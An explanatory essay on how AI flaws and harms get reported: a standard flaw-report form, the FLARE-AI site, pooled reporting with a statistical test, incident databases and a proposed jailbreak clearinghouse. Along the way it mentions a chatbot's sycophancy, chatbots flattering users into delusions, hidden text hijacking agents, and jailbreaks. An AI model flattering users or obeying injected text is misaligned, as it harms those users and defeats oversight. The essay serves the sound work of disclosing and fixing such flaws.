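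McGregor suggests that companies collect incident reports internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Many companies already collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". His plan could get more flaws fixed, which matters most. But outsiders would learn little about which reports the company had ignored. The most responsible developers would also still share the blame for the least responsible, which McGregor told Bloomberg Government happens when governments do not collect good safety statistics.

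He advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments have long collected reports of security flaws and companies object less. They could move on to other safety incidents once they have the staff and procedures. This is probably the quickest way to get a working system, but it would again put hacking first, and someone a chatbot had deluded would have to wait for the second stage.

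## Reporting systems run outside the developers

People deluded by a chatbot may not have to wait for governments to reach the second stage, because researchers and nonprofits have begun to build their own reporting systems. Some forward each report to whoever could fix the flaw, while others pool reports and look for patterns. These systems can help with most of the steps between a user noticing something unexpected and the flaw being fixed. The last step is harder because usually only the developer can change the model.

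### Three proposals from 2025

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors made three proposals, which Longpre and Appel summarize. One is a standard flaw report that would name the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the reporter should also say how often bad answers appear. Engineers can use that rate to estimate how many attempts they will need to reproduce the flaw, but a researcher with a script can measure the rate far more easily than someone typing on a phone.

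The group also wants every developer to run a dedicated program for handling flaw reports, since many companies offer only an email address. Reporters could stay anonymous and still talk to the developer while its engineers reproduce and fix the flaw. The program would cover safety as well as security. The developer would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken its rules. Anthropic's current safe harbor is weaker, because the company alone decides whether the researcher made a good-faith effort. A clear promise would also help researchers measure how often a flaw appears, since terms of service that prohibit "automatic data collection" can deter them from running hundreds of trials.

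Finally, the group proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward reports to everyone affected. A flaw in one model often appears in similar ones, and companies don't always tell the public when they build models into products, so a user may not know who else to tell. The center would identify those parties, decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret, and handle requests for more time.

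Developers would have to agree to the flaw programs and the legal promise, but outsiders could build the form and the center without their permission. Stanford HAI reported that the team planned to build a prototype website and was discussing a pilot of the center with partners.

### FLARE-AI from form to delivery

The FLARE-AI website opened as a demo on July 1, 2026. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organizations could spend a day or more filling out forms. FLARE-AI is meant to replace those forms with one.

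Suppose the deluded user opens the site. It asks three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the site stops the report and directs the user to the authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Otherwise, the site uses the other two answers to sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The deluded user would answer yes, no and no, which presumably makes the report a real-world incident.

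The form then requires six pieces of information: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the kind of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, and users can say if they don't know which model they used. They can select psychological harm as an impact. A longer version of the form, with up to 30 fields, adds details such as steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence files and separate severity ratings for the individual and society. The site also shows the policies that apply to the chosen system, which should help a user explain why a strange conversation counts as a flaw.

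FLARE-AI seems to do fairly well at keeping its form short while still collecting useful reports. In a survey of 12 reporting systems by Longpre and colleagues, its form required no more fields than OpenAI's but covered 22 kinds of information, compared with OpenAI's 8.

FLARE-AI turns a user's answers into a file that other organizations' software can read. The file labels each part of the report, so a program can find the model's name, look up its developer and add that company to the list of recipients. The site suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases as recipients, and the user chooses which to include. Users can also download the file and send it themselves. The site keeps no copy by default.

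In the demo, however, only a few organizations receive reports directly. For the others, the site gives users a list of suggested recipients and a file that they have to send themselves.

FLARE-AI has a working connection to CERT/CC, the coordination center for software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This review may help ordinary users more than the form itself, because their reports are most likely to fail when nobody reads them. But the experts specialize in security, so they would probably know how to handle a report of hidden text that hijacks an agent. It is less clear what they would do with a report that an AI system had flattered a user for a month.

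### What FLARE-AI has yet to show

Longpre and colleagues leave the tool's effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. The launch post includes an invitation to file a "first test report" but no figures for reports received or flaws fixed. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage. A developer that ignores reports sent to it directly can also ignore those sent through FLARE-AI, although copies sent to other organizations would make the flaw harder to hide.

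It is also unclear whether ordinary users can complete the form. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed problems such as confusing terms. But the designers did not consult ordinary users. Some academics asked whether the form was meant for everyday users or experts, and the designers decided to serve both, with plain labels and pop-up definitions. They could test this cheaply by asking 50 people who have complained about a chatbot on Reddit to complete a report, and watching where any give up.

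### Pooling weak reports

A form is of little help to a user who has only a vague suspicion. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting for such cases. People affected by a particular system report bad experiences with it, and an administrator pools the reports over time and acts if they show a pattern, so no single report has to prove anything. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside group.

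Two American systems show why pooling needs to be deliberate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond, so the person complaining gets an answer, which is more than most AI users can expect. But the bureau does not look for patterns in its database. Academics have found troubling trends there, yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analyzing the whole database. The national system for suspected vaccine side effects, like Britain's Yellow Card scheme, pools reports to find patterns rather than to answer each one, and this has led to the discovery of several side effects. AI users would benefit from both an answer and a search for patterns.

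Dai and colleagues also compare two ChatGPT problems from spring 2025. People complained about its sycophancy on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed how many others agreed, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Stories of "spiritual delusions" appeared mostly on Reddit as separate accounts, each about one person or family. By June, OpenAI had published no comparable response to them. Dai and colleagues suggest that the lack of a visible count of these reports may be one reason, but acknowledge that delusions are also much harder to fix than a bad update.

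A developer that runs its own reporting system knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also keep embarrassing results to itself. An outside group running one can go to the press or to court, but it sees little beyond the reports.

### A test for over-represented groups

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) designed a statistical test for deciding when a pattern is real, in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The test flags a group if its share of reports is more than β times its share of users. The administrator chooses β.

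Suppose speakers of one language make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and β is 2. The test asks whether they send more than 20% of the reports. One version works like a series of bets that they do. The score starts at 1. Each report from a speaker of the language multiplies it by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the speakers sent exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier would be

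0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

The score would then have no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reached 200 would be at most 1 in 200. If 22 of the first 55 reports come from speakers of the language, the score is

1.8²² × 0.8³³ ≈ 262

An administrator who tests 20 languages at once and flags any whose score reaches 200 has at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them. This language passes 200, so the administrator flags it. This 10% limit holds even if staff check the score after every report, so they don't have to wait for a study to end. The published method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive, because fixed bets can miss smaller differences.

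The flag shows that these speakers report more than their share, which is not the same as suffering more faults. They might simply complain more readily. If they send at most *b* times as many reports per fault as the average user, then

their rate of faults ÷ the average rate ≥ β ÷ *b*

If *b* is 1.25, they encounter faults at least 1.6 times as often as average, but if *b* is 2, that minimum falls to 1 and the flag is not evidence of extra harm.

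### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers who later analyzed the reports found that young men were most at risk. With β at 2, the betting version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29, out of 29 groups, after 61 reports, which had arrived by March 23, 2021. Two other versions needed 34 and 69 reports. These are very small numbers for a national safety system, and a popular chatbot could collect as many reports in a day.

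But the test covered only reports that mentioned myocarditis. Doctors had already published cases, so there was a reason to check those reports. The test showed who was suffering from a known problem, but somebody had to notice the problem first.

For mortgages, the researchers used real data on rejected applications but simulated who would complain. They were looking for groups that lenders often rejected despite healthy levels of debt. With β at 1.2, the betting version raised its first flag after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who complained. The groups it flagged were rejected in this way about 1.7 times as often as average. With β at 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports. A faster version of the test was sometimes much less accurate. In one simulation, where people with the worst finances complained most, the groups it flagged first had rates of such rejections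 that averaged only 5% above normal.

The administrator of an AI reporting system would also have trouble finding out each group's share of users. The government publishes figures on who has been vaccinated, but an outside group would probably need the developer to reveal how many people use its chatbot in each language. The report form would have to record the language too.

The test's most serious weakness is that it can miss problems among people who rarely report them. Suppose speakers of a language meet a fault three times as often as average but send only a third as many reports per fault. They would still make up their normal 10% of reports, so the test would not flag them. Dai and colleagues note that researchers are working on ways to estimate differences in reporting rates. Until those methods work for chatbots, an absence of flags should not reassure a developer about users who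 rarely complain.

An administrator could also compare groups that aren't demographic, such as short and very long conversations, as long as reports record the length. If conversations of more than 200 messages made up 1% of use but 10% of complaints about distress, the developer would have good reason to investigate long conversations, even if its engineers could not reproduce any delusions.

### Databases that depend on the press

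The best-known public collections of AI failures draw on different material. The AI Incident Database covers actual harms and near misses, whether from AI errors or malicious use, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What Experts Can Learn Tracking AI Harms* (2026). Anyone can submit an incident, but Longpre and colleagues describe the database as collecting reports that have appeared in the news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI headlines from around the world.

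A case therefore usually needs press coverage before it can enter either collection. Journalists covered Allan Brooks's case, but somebody with the same experience and no coverage would probably be missing. The number of entries also depends partly on journalists' interest, so it will fall if they tire of stories about chatbot delusions, even if the delusions continue.

Many entries would not help an engineer. Dai and colleagues cite, for example, an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. This is an important story about how an institution used AI, but it does not identify a fault in a model's behavior.

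The databases can still help people whom a developer has ignored. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have to check them, so a company can find a published case there that its own support desk dismissed. FLARE-AI could also reduce the databases' dependence on journalists by sending them users' reports directly. The databases' editors would have to decide how to handle reports that no journalist had checked.

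### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to accept jailbreaks from users and researchers all year, grade them on a standard scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would get a reasonable time to fix the flaw, after which researchers could publish their findings and collect a bounty. The organization would also publish how often it received jailbreaks, how serious they were, and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

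The model for these systems is CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. It publishes flaws after a limited period of secrecy, so no company can suppress one indefinitely. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that outside disclosure makes companies release patches much faster. Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to xAI. If he could also have reported it to an organization like CERT/CC, someone there would have graded it and warned other developers, whether or not xAI replied.

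Central grading would also save work. Daniel Stenberg of curl now receives many well-written reports produced with AI. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each one takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. If 1,000 reports each went to 12 organizations, and every recipient spent an hour on each, they would spend 12,000 hours in total. If a clearinghouse read each report once and forwarded 50 of them to all 12 organizations, it would spend 1,000 hours and the recipients 600. This filtering is more necessary when tools make it easy to send one report everywhere.

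Some parts of the CERT model fit AI less well. Longpre and colleagues point out that an AI model has no clear line between exploited and unexploited states, and that users of an online service often cannot see which version they are using. Outsiders may therefore struggle to confirm a flaw or its fix.

Threatening to publish also puts less pressure on developers when the flaw is among the most dangerous. When a software company misses its deadline, CERT/CC can publish a warning that lets customers protect themselves. A responsible organization would not publish a working method for extracting weapons instructions because a developer was slow to fix it. It could announce that a named company had left a severe jailbreak unfixed for 90 days without describing the method, which would embarrass the company and give criminals very little help.

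Ordinary users would gain less than researchers, because the clearinghouse would handle jailbreaks, which most people never look for. It would also check the identity of everyone who submitted one and require suitable confidentiality terms. These precautions are sensible for weapons information but would be excessive for a complaint about a chatbot's poor memory. The organization would need a separate, simpler process for such complaints.

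The US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the order behind it concerns finding, confirming and patching software vulnerabilities. A report about a delusion would almost certainly fall outside that scope, and one about a jailbreak might too.

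The table compares the systems at each step of the reporting chain, assuming that FLARE-AI's delivery becomes fully active and that someone builds the clearinghouse.

| Step | FLARE-AI | Pooled reporting | News-based databases | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | Little help | Little help | May alert people who read the coverage | Little help |
| Finding a channel | Large help | Depends on publicity | A journalist may do it | Large help for jailbreaks |
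| Filing a report | Large help | Large help if the form is short | A journalist may do it | Some help, but with identity checks |
| Getting it read | Some help, through CERT/CC | Large help, as part of a pool | Some help, after press coverage | Large help |
| Reproducing the fault | Some help, from better details | A pattern can justify a search | Little help | Some help, from expert checks |
| Getting a fix | No power over developers | Strongest if the developer runs it | Publicity | Deadlines and publicity |

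### Who would pay

An outside system also has to last long enough for users to hear of it. Dai and colleagues warn that foundations fund many independent audits and that many of the groups behind them shut down. UberCheats, a browser extension that once attracted praise, has disappeared. A reporting system that closes after two years would lose the long series of reports that makes pooling worthwhile.

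Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating developers fund the clearinghouse's bounties. The companies can afford it, but a developer that disliked its grades could threaten to leave. Fixing payments several years in advance would weaken that threat. Public funding is another option, and the flaw-reporting bill in Congress would let NIST have a university run a national database. Either arrangement could keep a channel open, but a developer would still decide whether to repair its model.
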